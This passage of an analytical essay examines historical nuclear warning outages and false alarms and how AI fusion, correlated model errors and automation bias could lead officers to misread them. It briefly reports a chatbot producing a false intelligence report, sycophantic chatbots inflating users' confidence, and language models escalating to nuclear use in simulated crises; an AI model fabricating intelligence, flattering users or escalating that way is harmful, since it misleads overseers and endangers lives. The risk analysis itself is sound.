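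The officers could think of two explanations, an attack or an equipment fault, and neither seemed likely. American intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for war, and there were so many duplicate circuits that, in theory, they could not all fail together. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered the alert bombers to their runways without waiting to find out which it was. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, but SAC let the bombers keep moving, and half the force was in position twelve and a half minutes after Power's order.

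Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a redundant system, with two separate data routes from each of the two radar stations then working, in Greenland and Alaska. One of the Greenland routes used a submarine cable and the other used radio signals bounced off the lower atmosphere. The Air Force had completed the last of the four routes only that September. But all four ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the data on to SAC's display. Fryklund reported that the backup lines had all run together at one point, and that the trouble occurred there.

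The details are less certain. The Air Force did not publish the exact cause, though Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to a single telephone switch in Colorado. It also says a bomber crew prevented a response by speaking directly to one of the radar stations, whereas in Fryklund's account, written within months of the event, the lines came back without intervention by a crew. *Threatening Coincidence* also refers to three radar stations, although the third, in England, did not begin operating until 1963.

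People can compare false data with other evidence, but when data stop arriving, the other evidence may be lost too. In 1961, the fault that cut SAC off from the radars also cut it off from the people it would have asked about them.

Channels can fail together even if they share no equipment. On 23 May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American missile-warning radars at all three stations, which were thousands of kilometres apart. According to National Geographic, officers at SAC had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural or Soviet jamming to hide an attack. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that Israel and its neighbours were on the brink of the Six-Day War and that up to half of the American bomber force could be on alert at any moment.

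The Air Force had space-weather forecasters working with NORAD, although the field was new. Delores Knipp, a space physicist who reconstructed the incident, told CBS News that these forecasters were trying to convince the chain of command that the sun was to blame while SAC was making more aircraft ready to launch. The two sets of information apparently came together at the Pentagon on their way to the president. Settling the matter took people who were watching the sun, because the storm could have disturbed any additional radars too.

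The most recent case involved the missiles rather than the warning sensors. On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) put this at one-ninth of the American land-based force. Five launch control centres were supposed to take turns checking each missile's condition. One began transmitting out of turn, according to an Air Force spokesman cited in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (2010). The messages then blocked each other, which Air & Space Forces Magazine compared to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

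Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) reported that the silos' intrusion alarms were also offline, so crews at their consoles could not rule out a break-in. Security forces with cameras spent several hours visiting all 50 sites and found no sign of sabotage. Early reports blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied. Investigators suspected a circuit board, and DefenceTalk's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* adds that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s.

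Officials said an airborne control centre could still have launched the missiles, and there was no crisis at the time. But 45 minutes is longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. If warning sensors stopped sending data for that long during a war, leaders might have to judge the cause before engineers could tell them.

### Why backups fail together

In a common-cause failure, one fault causes several channels to fail. Such failures weaken a system with backups more than one might expect. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

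Suppose that two warning channels each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both. If *p* is the chance that one channel errs on a given day and *c* is the share of errors with a common cause, then:

chance that both err = *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

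The first term is the chance of a common fault, and the second is the chance that two separate faults coincide. If *p* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.05, the first is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. The two channels therefore err together about 50 times as often as they would if they were independent.

| Share of errors with a common cause | How often both channels err on the same day | Compared with independent channels |
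|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 2,700 years | – |
| 5% | Once in 54 years | 51 times as often |
| 50% | Once in 5.5 years | 500 times as often |
| All | Once in 2.7 years | 1,000 times as often |

Even this understates the difference, because one channel's false alarm would be unlikely to confirm the other's unless they came within a few minutes of each other. If the window is ten minutes, independent errors on the same day will fall within it about one time in 72, whereas a common fault will often affect both channels at once. Common faults would then make false confirmation about 3,600 times as frequent as it would be with independent channels.

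Adding a third channel helps little if it is exposed to the same common faults. Three independent channels would all err on the same day once in a billion days. With the 5% share of common faults, they would do so about once in 55 years, compared with 54 for two channels. In this example, money spent on another sensor would be almost wasted, while halving the common faults would nearly halve the risk. The Air Force learned a similar lesson in 1961, when its four routes from the radars all met in one place.

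A backup may also protect against lost reports but not false ones. Under the American warning instruction of 2011, which Hayes reproduces, each report travels over both a fast everyday link and a slower one designed to survive an attack, and software then deletes the duplicate. This makes it less likely that a report will be lost, but both links would carry the same false report, so the second link would not have helped with the simulated attack of 1979.

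### How one AI system can undo dual phenomenology

Under dual phenomenology, the share of faults common to the satellite and radar reports remains low only if the reports stay separate until someone compares them. AI could combine them earlier in at least three ways.

If a fusion model has learned a false pattern, it may report a missile that neither sensor would have reported alone, and the display may list both sensors as sources. The second channel adds no protection against errors that arise inside the model, as the bottom row of the table shows.

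The same can happen with a model that filters out false tracks, but the danger is a missed attack. If two separate filters each wrongly discard 3% of real launches, independently of each other, both will discard the same launch 9 times in 10,000. A single model that makes the same mistakes on both channels will do so 300 times in 10,000, and the staff would see no sign of the launch on either channel.

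The third way involves no faulty component. Software could use a satellite report to direct the radar's search, and then accept a weaker echo than usual along the predicted path. This would help confirm a real launch quickly, but the radar would no longer be an independent check on the satellite. Suppose the radar normally produces a false report one time in 1,000, and the lower standard raises this to one in 50 wherever the satellite has already made a mistake. The radar is then 20 times as likely to confirm a false satellite report.

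AI could also remove some of the clues that exposed earlier errors, such as the absurd and conflicting numbers of June 1980. A model trained on realistic missile tracks would tend to make mistakes with plausible numbers and flight paths. If every command post used the same model, they would probably all see the same false attack, and only the sensors could expose the error. November 1979 is therefore the closer precedent for an AI error, because that display was also realistic and direct access to the satellites and radars exposed it.

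In 1980 this direct access was incomplete. The satellites, and the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four main command posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. So when SAC's display attributed 2,020 missiles to the Arctic radars, SAC had no direct feed from those radars. It could check the satellite data or ask NORAD. After the incident, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A modern command post could apply the same rule to an AI system's output if it still had direct feeds and people who could read them.

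Fusion could still be worthwhile, because a good model might detect that a satellite report has no matching radar echo faster than a tired officer would, and might dismiss more false alarms than it created. The net effect depends on how many of the remaining errors affect both channels, which an overall accuracy figure does not measure.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Research on language models, the kind behind chatbots, suggests that using a different model for each channel helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

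Models from the same company, or with the same design, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, another 2025 paper, likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers might therefore provide less independence than it appears to.

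The same model can also give different answers to the same request. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model one request 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers varied mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. Other users' requests at that moment could therefore affect the answer. His team rewrote the relevant software and got 1,000 identical answers, but the model ran more slowly.

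In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) concluded that recent gains in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability. They tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and measured their robustness, predictability, safety and consistency across repeated runs.

These figures should not be used directly in the formula for common-cause failure, because the 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while *c* is the share of all errors that have a common cause. The tasks are also very different. A program that classifies infrared tracks is likely to be a much smaller, specialised model that was not trained on internet text. Radar echoes and infrared images have less in common than the texts on which rival chatbots train, so models trained on them may well make less correlated errors.

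The results apply more directly to the language models that staff might use to summarise intelligence during a crisis. If two headquarters used different chatbots and both concluded that an enemy was preparing to strike, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. The lesson for detection software is that models trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, whoever builds them. An infrared model and a radar model trained on data from the same few wars might both miss an unusual type of missile.

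He's experiment also points to a problem specific to shared computers. If a warning model ran on the same servers as conventional planning tools, a surge of conventional work could change its scores slightly. This would nearly always make no difference. But a track that scored just below the reporting threshold in a peacetime test might score just above it on a busy day in wartime. Engineers who replayed the data afterwards on an idle machine might not reproduce the error. NORAD had this kind of trouble in 1979 and 1980 with much simpler computers. Keeping the batch size constant, or giving the warning model its own machines, should prevent the problem.

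At the rates in the illustration, testers who tried to measure the correlation in real warning software by watching both channels would expect to wait 54 years for a single joint failure. It would be faster to give both models difficult examples, such as overlapping plumes or partial data, and count how often both fail on the same one. This would at least show whether the two channels had similar weaknesses, although the testers would still have to think of the right examples.

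### Using AI to find faults

AI could also help staff recognise faults. The simplest approach, a proposal that Agahi describes, is to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings. A better one is to predict each sensor's readings from those of the others. If one radar's readings repeatedly conflict with those of neighbouring radars, and satellite data match the neighbours, the first radar is probably faulty.

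AI might have helped more in some of the five incidents than in others. In 2010, a program that monitored the timing of messages might have taken only seconds to find the control centre that was transmitting out of turn. If it also had maintenance records from other bases, it might have linked the fault to the failures of the late 1990s. In 1967, a system that received both solar observations and radar data could have suggested the right explanation at once. AI would have been less useful to SAC in 1961, because the fault had cut off the data it would have needed.

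Much of the work of preventing such failures does not require AI. After the two false alarms of June 1980, NORAD changed the filler message so it no longer resembled an attack warning, added a mathematical check for corrupted messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. These were ordinary engineering measures, and GAO expected them to prevent a repeat. AI is more likely to help with faults that nobody has anticipated. The program that NORAD installed between the two alarms was designed to detect one particular error, and it missed that error when it recurred three days later.

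The main difficulty is that a nuclear attack would also be unlike anything in the training data. A model that treats unusual readings as signs of a fault could therefore dismiss a real attack. A verdict of "fault" is also least reliable in wartime, when leaders most need it. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of faults but mistakes 10% of attacks on the sensors for faults. If faults cause 99 out of 100 outages in peacetime, a verdict of "fault" is right 99.9% of the time. If attacks cause nine out of ten outages in a war, it is right only half the time.

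A fault detector is therefore safer as a guide for engineers than as a filter on warnings. Engineers can use it to decide which radar to inspect or which link to switch to a spare, and if it is wrong they lose a few minutes. If it can suppress a report, a mistake could hide a real launch. The detector should also run separately from the model that fuses the data. Otherwise the same error might put a false missile on the screen and make the sensors behind it appear to be working.

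## How officers and leaders interpret an ambiguous loss or alarm

When a warning satellite stops transmitting, its operators may have to judge whether the cause is a fault or an attack. If it could be an attack, their superiors have to judge what the enemy is trying to achieve. These judgements depend on what people already believed as well as on the outage itself.

### Weighing the explanations

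Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy about to launch a nuclear attack would disable a warning satellite 90% of the time. On a day without a nuclear attack, there is a 0.5% chance that a conventional attack disables the satellite and a 2% chance that a fault does. An outage is then 36 times as likely if a nuclear attack is coming as if it is not (90 ÷ 2.5).

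| Chance of nuclear attack before the outage | Chance of conventional attack on the satellite | After the outage: fault | After the outage: conventional attack | After the outage: nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 59% | 15% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 9% | 87% | 4% |

On a quiet day, officers who see the outage should still think a nuclear attack very unlikely. If a crisis has already led them to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, the same outage should raise it to about 27%. The outage multiplies the odds of an attack by 36 in both cases, but the result is higher in the crisis because the crisis had already multiplied those odds by about 100. Few leaders would find 27% reassuring, even though a fault is still twice as likely as a nuclear attack.

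A crisis this serious would probably make conventional attacks on satellites more likely too. In the bottom row, the chance of such an attack is 20%, and the outage raises the chance of a nuclear attack only to 4%. Ignoring the conventional motive for attacking satellites would therefore overstate the nuclear danger nearly sevenfold.

A leader can also count the crisis twice. Suppose staff report a 27% chance of a nuclear attack, having already taken the crisis into account. If the leader assumes the figure is based on sensor data alone and adjusts it for the crisis, the odds rise a hundredfold again and the estimate reaches 97%. Fusion software could make this mistake easier. The threat software that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would use intelligence reports as well as sensor data, so its confidence score might already reflect the crisis, and an officer reading the score might not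 know that.

Shared software also affects how officers should interpret two failures at once. Leaving conventional attacks aside, suppose that two systems each have a fault on 2% of days, and that a nuclear attack would disable both 90% of the time. If the faults are independent, both systems fail together on only one day in 2,500. An officer who put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1% before the failures should raise it to 96% after them. If half of each system's faults come from shared software, joint faults are about 25 times as common and the correct figure is 47%, so an officer who did not know about the shared software would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

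Waiting helps if it brings independent evidence. Suppose officers who put the chance of an attack at 27% wait until the radars should have picked up any missiles, and the radars would detect a real attack 95% of the time. If the radars show nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the radar data pass through the same failed software, an empty screen is very weak evidence against an attack.

### Doubt in 1983, alarm in 1995

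Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American intercontinental missile in flight, and later four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at its command centre near Moscow, decided the system had malfunctioned. A rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits had caused the reports.

The warnings came less than four weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and while Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack. Petrov had reason to doubt the warnings even if he thought such an attack was plausible. He had been trained to expect a massive strike, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had found nothing after several minutes, though this was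 weak evidence at first because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon.

Petrov's superiors initially praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the military log. He received no reward, which he attributed to the embarrassment the incident had caused the people responsible for the system. If he was right, an officer who correctly doubted a warning could expect little recognition for it.

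Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. That probably depends on the system. A good classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit cloud might never have reported missiles. But a program that only classified infrared tracks would have lacked the knowledge of nuclear strategy behind Petrov's main argument. That argument is also weaker today, because American officials now worry about limited nuclear strikes, which might involve only a few missiles.

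On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. To operators at the Russian radar station at Olenegorsk, it looked like a Trident, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the message did not reach the radar crews. The rocket caused more alarm than the five missiles that the Soviet warning system had falsely reported in 1983.

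Relations with the United States were much better than in 1983, although many Russian officers remained suspicious. A single missile was plausible as the start of an attack because Russian planners already had in mind a scenario in which a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind their radars before the main attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was active, reportedly for the first time in an emergency. Working out the rocket's path took eight of the ten minutes the Russians allowed for a decision. Observers then saw that it was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

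Petrov found a small number of missiles reassuring, but the Russian officers of 1995 could see a single missile as the first step in a larger attack. Officers who expected an attack to begin that way would also find the loss of a shared AI system alarming.

### Assuming the worst

A crisis can also influence whom officials blame. In February 1998, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered a break-in on its military networks. Acton quotes Richard Clarke, a White House official, as saying they "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. It was reasonable to suspect Iraq, but the timing was weaker evidence than it seemed, because unrelated hackers could break in during a crisis as easily as at any other time.

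Finding out who is responsible for a cyber operation takes time, and the conclusions generally improve the longer investigators work. Acton points out that leaders in a crisis may have to act sooner.

People may also have personal reasons to suspect an attack. If a nuclear command system breaks down because of poor design or ageing parts, its operators may be tempted to blame a cyberattack, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible. Blaming an enemy avoids embarrassing anyone at home, whereas Petrov embarrassed his warning system's designers by blaming the machine.

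Finding no evidence of an intrusion may not calm leaders' suspicions. If they think a skilled attacker would leave no trace, the lack of one gives them little reason to revise an estimate they made out of fear. A false report of missiles is disproved when the missiles don't arrive, but investigators could search a network for weeks without being able to rule out an intrusion.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found that the officers he interviewed tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton cites these interviews, which Ellsberg described in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). Acton calls the example dated, since a complete blackout is now much less likely and American commanders no longer have advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, but he thinks the officers' instinct is still significant.

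These cases show that officials can jump to the worst explanation, but not how often they do, because historians write about the mistakes and rarely about outages that a duty officer correctly blamed on a bad cable. The Cold War conference figures suggest that American duty officers usually stayed calm, but the superpowers were not at war with each other then, and most of the reports probably concerned objects that staff could track. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how officers would interpret a sensor that went dead during a war.

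### With days to investigate

A series of technology failures in November 2026 shows how long it can take to explain an outage, even with full access to the equipment. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

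The FAA's failure most resembles the loss of a warning system, because radar data and communications became unreliable across much of the country at once. On Friday 13 November the agency stopped departures nationwide for about five hours. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). On Saturday, officials still had not established a definite cause, though routers appeared to be involved, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *‘Root Cause’ of Nationwide Ground Stop Is Unknown* (2026).

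By Monday, preliminary findings described in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (Rahmanan, 2026) had traced the failure to excessive network traffic, possibly from sites in Texas and Arkansas. A contractor had been installing a router at the Arkansas site. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and the problem spread to 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres.

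The first explanation turned out to be roughly right, so engineers can sometimes identify the likely cause within hours, but warning staff would have only minutes.

The FAA also had a safe response, whether the cause was a fault or an attack. It could stop departures while about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed. Nuclear commanders have no equally safe option, because an enemy may mistake even their precautions for preparation to attack.

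AI is affecting both the number of outages and people's suspicions about them. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reported that AI tools were finding so many software flaws that the rush to fix them had made attacks hard to distinguish from updates. If faults become more common, an outage is weaker evidence of an attack. In the illustration, raising the fault rate from 2% to 4% lowers the 27% estimate to 17%. But officers could make this adjustment only if they knew the rate had changed, and AI may be making attacks more common too. Most of the failures that month had innocent explanations, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues also mention a cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system, so it would have been wrong to assume that every failure was innocent.

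### Trusting the machine

The officers in these examples had to interpret an outage or alarm themselves. An AI system might offer them an explanation, which they may accept too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that people could surrender their judgement to an automated system in a crisis, and that automation often copes badly with events that require an understanding of the wider context. But it also argued that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time.

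Automation bias can lead officers to accept many more false alarms, even though a human remains in the loop. Suppose that officers who examine the evidence themselves would accept 5% of a model's false alarms. If they defer to the model half of the time without checking, they will accept about 53%, more than ten times as many.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated among American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and discovered that an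 analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The account relies on anonymous sources, and the risk of war is their judgement. But the error got through several levels of command before anyone examined how the analyst had reached the conclusion. A missile, unlike a ship, moves too fast to allow such a late check. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that, according to several officials, different parts of the government were using different AI tools under different safety standards. An officer receiving a report might therefore not know whether AI had helped to write it or how reliable the tool was.

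Experiments give a more mixed picture. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a brief introduction to an AI tool may not teach officers when to doubt it. But the participants were members of the public with little at stake. Warning crews have far more training, and may become either better at spotting errors or more used to the machine being right.

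Defense One (2026) describes two newer studies of language models. Researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time checking the answers and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots that agree too readily with users can give them false confidence. That could matter in a crisis if an officer who already suspected an attack asked a chatbot to assess the evidence. Neither study tested warning staff, and both are relevant mainly to chatbots that summarise intelligence, not to detection software.

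Distrust would not always be safer. If an AI system correctly reported that an outage was a fault, officers who refused to believe it might put forces on alert for no reason. Ideally, people would trust a system about as much as its performance justifies, but events such as nuclear attacks are so rare that nobody has enough experience to know how much that is.

### When the information is correct

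Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without recommending a strike or giving false information. It could overwhelm leaders with warnings, images and reports faster than they can absorb them. For example, an AI system might correctly detect that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official might interpret this as possible preparation for an attack, when the launchers could equally be dispersing for their own protection.

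Slovic and Lin support the argument with survey experiments on nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presents in full. Participants considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could either continue and win or end sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, in a separate group told that the strike would kill 2 million.

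Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, mostly because people now chose the smaller strike. The way the options were presented was enough to change people's choices, and Slovic and Lin point out that this required no false information.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about how officers and leaders interpret ambiguous alarms, because it studied members of the public and concerned a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, a warning display also has to present alternatives, and a system that showed only "nuclear attack" might well produce a different reaction from one that also listed a fault and a conventional attack. Researchers could test this fairly easily with trained officers.

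### Wargames and simulations

The best-known experiment on weaknesses in nuclear command, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), gives some reason for optimism. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer analysed a wargame with 580 players. Teams advised the leaders of a nuclear-armed country during a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, and whether the team had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's system.

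The researchers found that teams with the vulnerability had no immediate incentive to strike first out of fear of losing control over their nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams that had the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces. The vulnerability did encourage some teams to automate their nuclear forces or delegate authority to launch them, and either measure could make an accident more likely later.

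This is evidence against the simplest version of crisis instability, in which vulnerability quickly leads to nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about misinterpretation, because the players knew a vulnerability existed but did not have to work out within minutes why a screen had gone blank. They also knew it was a game, which may have made them more careful or more reckless than real advisers.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (*AI Arms and Influence*). At least one tactical nuclear weapon was used in 95% of the games. Sometimes the simulation accidentally made a move more aggressive than the one a model had chosen. That model was told about the accident, but its opponent saw only the action. A government faces a similar problem when an attack on a conventional target also damages its nuclear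 warning systems.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, points out that the simulated accidents could only make a move more aggressive and occurred only after a crisis had reached the nuclear threshold. This design flaw pushed the games towards escalation when they were most dangerous. The simulation can show how a model responds to an apparent provocation, but the frequency of all-out war in the games is partly a result of the rules.

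RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports less alarming simulation results. The models did not automatically proceed to an all-out exchange, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. These results are compatible with Payne's figure, because a crisis can involve a limited nuclear strike without becoming an all-out war.

None of these simulations can show how human warning staff would behave. Language models have learned from human writing about nuclear strategy, which may include more dramatic escalation than real crises do, and the models have no fear of dying in the war. The results are more relevant if officers use such models to explain an enemy's behaviour. If a model often describes accidental escalation as deliberate, a tired officer might accept that interpretation. To measure this risk, researchers could show officers the same ambiguous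 outage with and without a model's explanation, give them a few minutes to respond, and compare their estimates of the chance of attack.

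## Whether a misreading would lead to nuclear use

A leader who wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack may be coming still has to decide how to respond, and firing nuclear weapons is only one option. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), Kroenig and Massa, who work on nuclear strategy at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argue that hardly any leader would choose it. They conclude that the United States can keep using dual-use systems, and keep planning to attack those of its enemies, without much risk of nuclear war.

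### Why leaders might hold back

Kroenig and Massa complain that writers on entanglement often refer to escalation spirals without explaining why anyone would order a nuclear strike. They think most of these accounts rest on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state afraid of losing its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma because the state could instead negotiate, surrender, hit back with conventional weapons, or attack in space or through computer networks. It could also protect its arsenal by sending submarines to sea and moving its mobile missiles.

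Kroenig and Massa argue that striking first is almost always the worst of these options. If the enemy can retaliate, the first strike brings about the very attack the leader feared. A limited strike would not solve the problem, because it works mainly by threatening that more will follow, and a state about to lose its arsenal cannot make that threat convincingly. They accept that a leader facing invasion, with nothing left to lose, might use nuclear weapons to force an end to the war, but that would be deliberate escalation.

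They add that there is often no time to strike first. A bomber detected by radar 100 kilometres from its target and flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour will arrive in six minutes. In that time the defenders would have to identify it, reach their leader, get a decision and launch. Blair's timeline, in which American missiles leave their silos 22 to 27 minutes after an enemy launch, supports this argument. But the example concerns a weapon that is already close. A government that has lost a warning satellite may fear an attack for hours or days, and it could act before any bomber takes off.

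Kroenig and Massa also ask readers to imagine themselves as the leader. Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near American and NATO airspace, yet they argue that no serious Western analyst would advise a nuclear strike in response, and they see no reason to expect worse judgement in Beijing. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, proposes a similar but less reassuring exercise, asking American officials to imagine how they, Congress and social media would react if someone attacked an American missile-warning radar. The two conclusions can both be right, because bomber patrols are routine and an attack on a radar would be an act of war.

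Part of their evidence on China may be out of date. In 2021 they pointed out that Chinese missile units did not normally hold nuclear warheads, and they doubted that new silos showed a move towards launching on warning. Bahney and Péczeli, writing at an American nuclear weapons laboratory the same year, thought in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* that this move was already under way. Launching on warning requires a country to keep warheads on at least some of its missiles.

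### If the attack seems to have begun

The main reason not to strike first is that the enemy would retaliate. The threat of retaliation deters a leader much less if they think enemy missiles are already in flight, because they expect nuclear explosions whatever they do. A rational leader with false information could therefore strike first by mistake. Kroenig and Massa dismiss arguments that rely on irrational leaders, who might start a war for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday", but that objection does not apply to a leader who is misinformed.

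A simple rule shows how sure such a leader would have to be. Let *p* be the chance that a nuclear attack is under way, *C* the harm a response would do if there is no attack, and *B* the benefit of the response if there is one. On average, responding is better than waiting if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The values below are illustrative, with the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake set at 100.

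| Response | Harm if there is no attack (*C*) | Benefit if there is one (*B*) | Worth doing if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, with little hope of limiting the damage | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Launch, in the belief that it would greatly limit the damage | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Disperse missiles and put bombers on alert | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The top row is close to Kroenig and Massa's argument. A country with submarines safely at sea can retaliate later, so it gains little by launching early, and its leader should be almost certain before doing so. In the earlier example of a satellite failing during a crisis, the chance of an attack rose to 27%, which is far too low to justify a launch but high enough to justify an alert. However, errors of reasoning could push a leader's estimate past even the highest threshold. In the same set of examples, counting the crisis twice produced an estimate of 97%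 and overlooking shared software produced one of 96%, both above that threshold.

A false belief in damage limitation is dangerous because, as the middle row shows, a leader who did not share Acton's doubts that it could work would launch on weaker evidence. American policy may be moving away from damage limitation. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, cites an NBC News report that the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy will give it less weight. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that neither the United States nor China would be able to "absolutely dominate" the other.

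The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) supports that change, arguing that American plans for damage limitation give Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. But it opposes the review's other main proposal, to add options for limited nuclear strikes. Admiral Correll of Strategic Command says these options would make rivals less willing to use nuclear weapons in a regional war. They could also make a rival more likely to misread a warning, since a government that knows its enemy has many limited options has more reason to suspect a limited strike when its sensors fail.

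Kroenig and Massa's criticism of "use it or lose it" does not refute the argument about misinterpreted warning, because a state could misread a warning as a limited strike without fearing that it was about to be disarmed. Their question of why a state would then use nuclear weapons first still stands, and the usual answer is that it would probably begin with a milder response.

### Alerts, threats and delegated authority

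Many of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list are steps that other writers fear. One is to deliberately raise the risk of nuclear war, through alerts or veiled threats, in the hope that the enemy will back down. They concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly lead to an accidental detonation, and that this may deserve further study. Acton similarly thinks Russia is unlikely to answer attacks on its warning radars with nuclear weapons, but says it might make threats or put its nuclear forces on higher alert to deter further attacks. The two sides thus largely agree about what the first response would be, but disagree about how dangerous it would be.

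Alerts and dispersal may look like preparation to fire, and public threats are hard to take back. Delegating launch authority allows a country to retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders, but an officer who lost contact with headquarters might then have to decide alone whether the silence meant an attack. The wargame with 580 players supports both sides of the question of whether a misreading would lead to nuclear use, since teams with a vulnerable command system did not rush to strike first but sometimes delegated launch authority.

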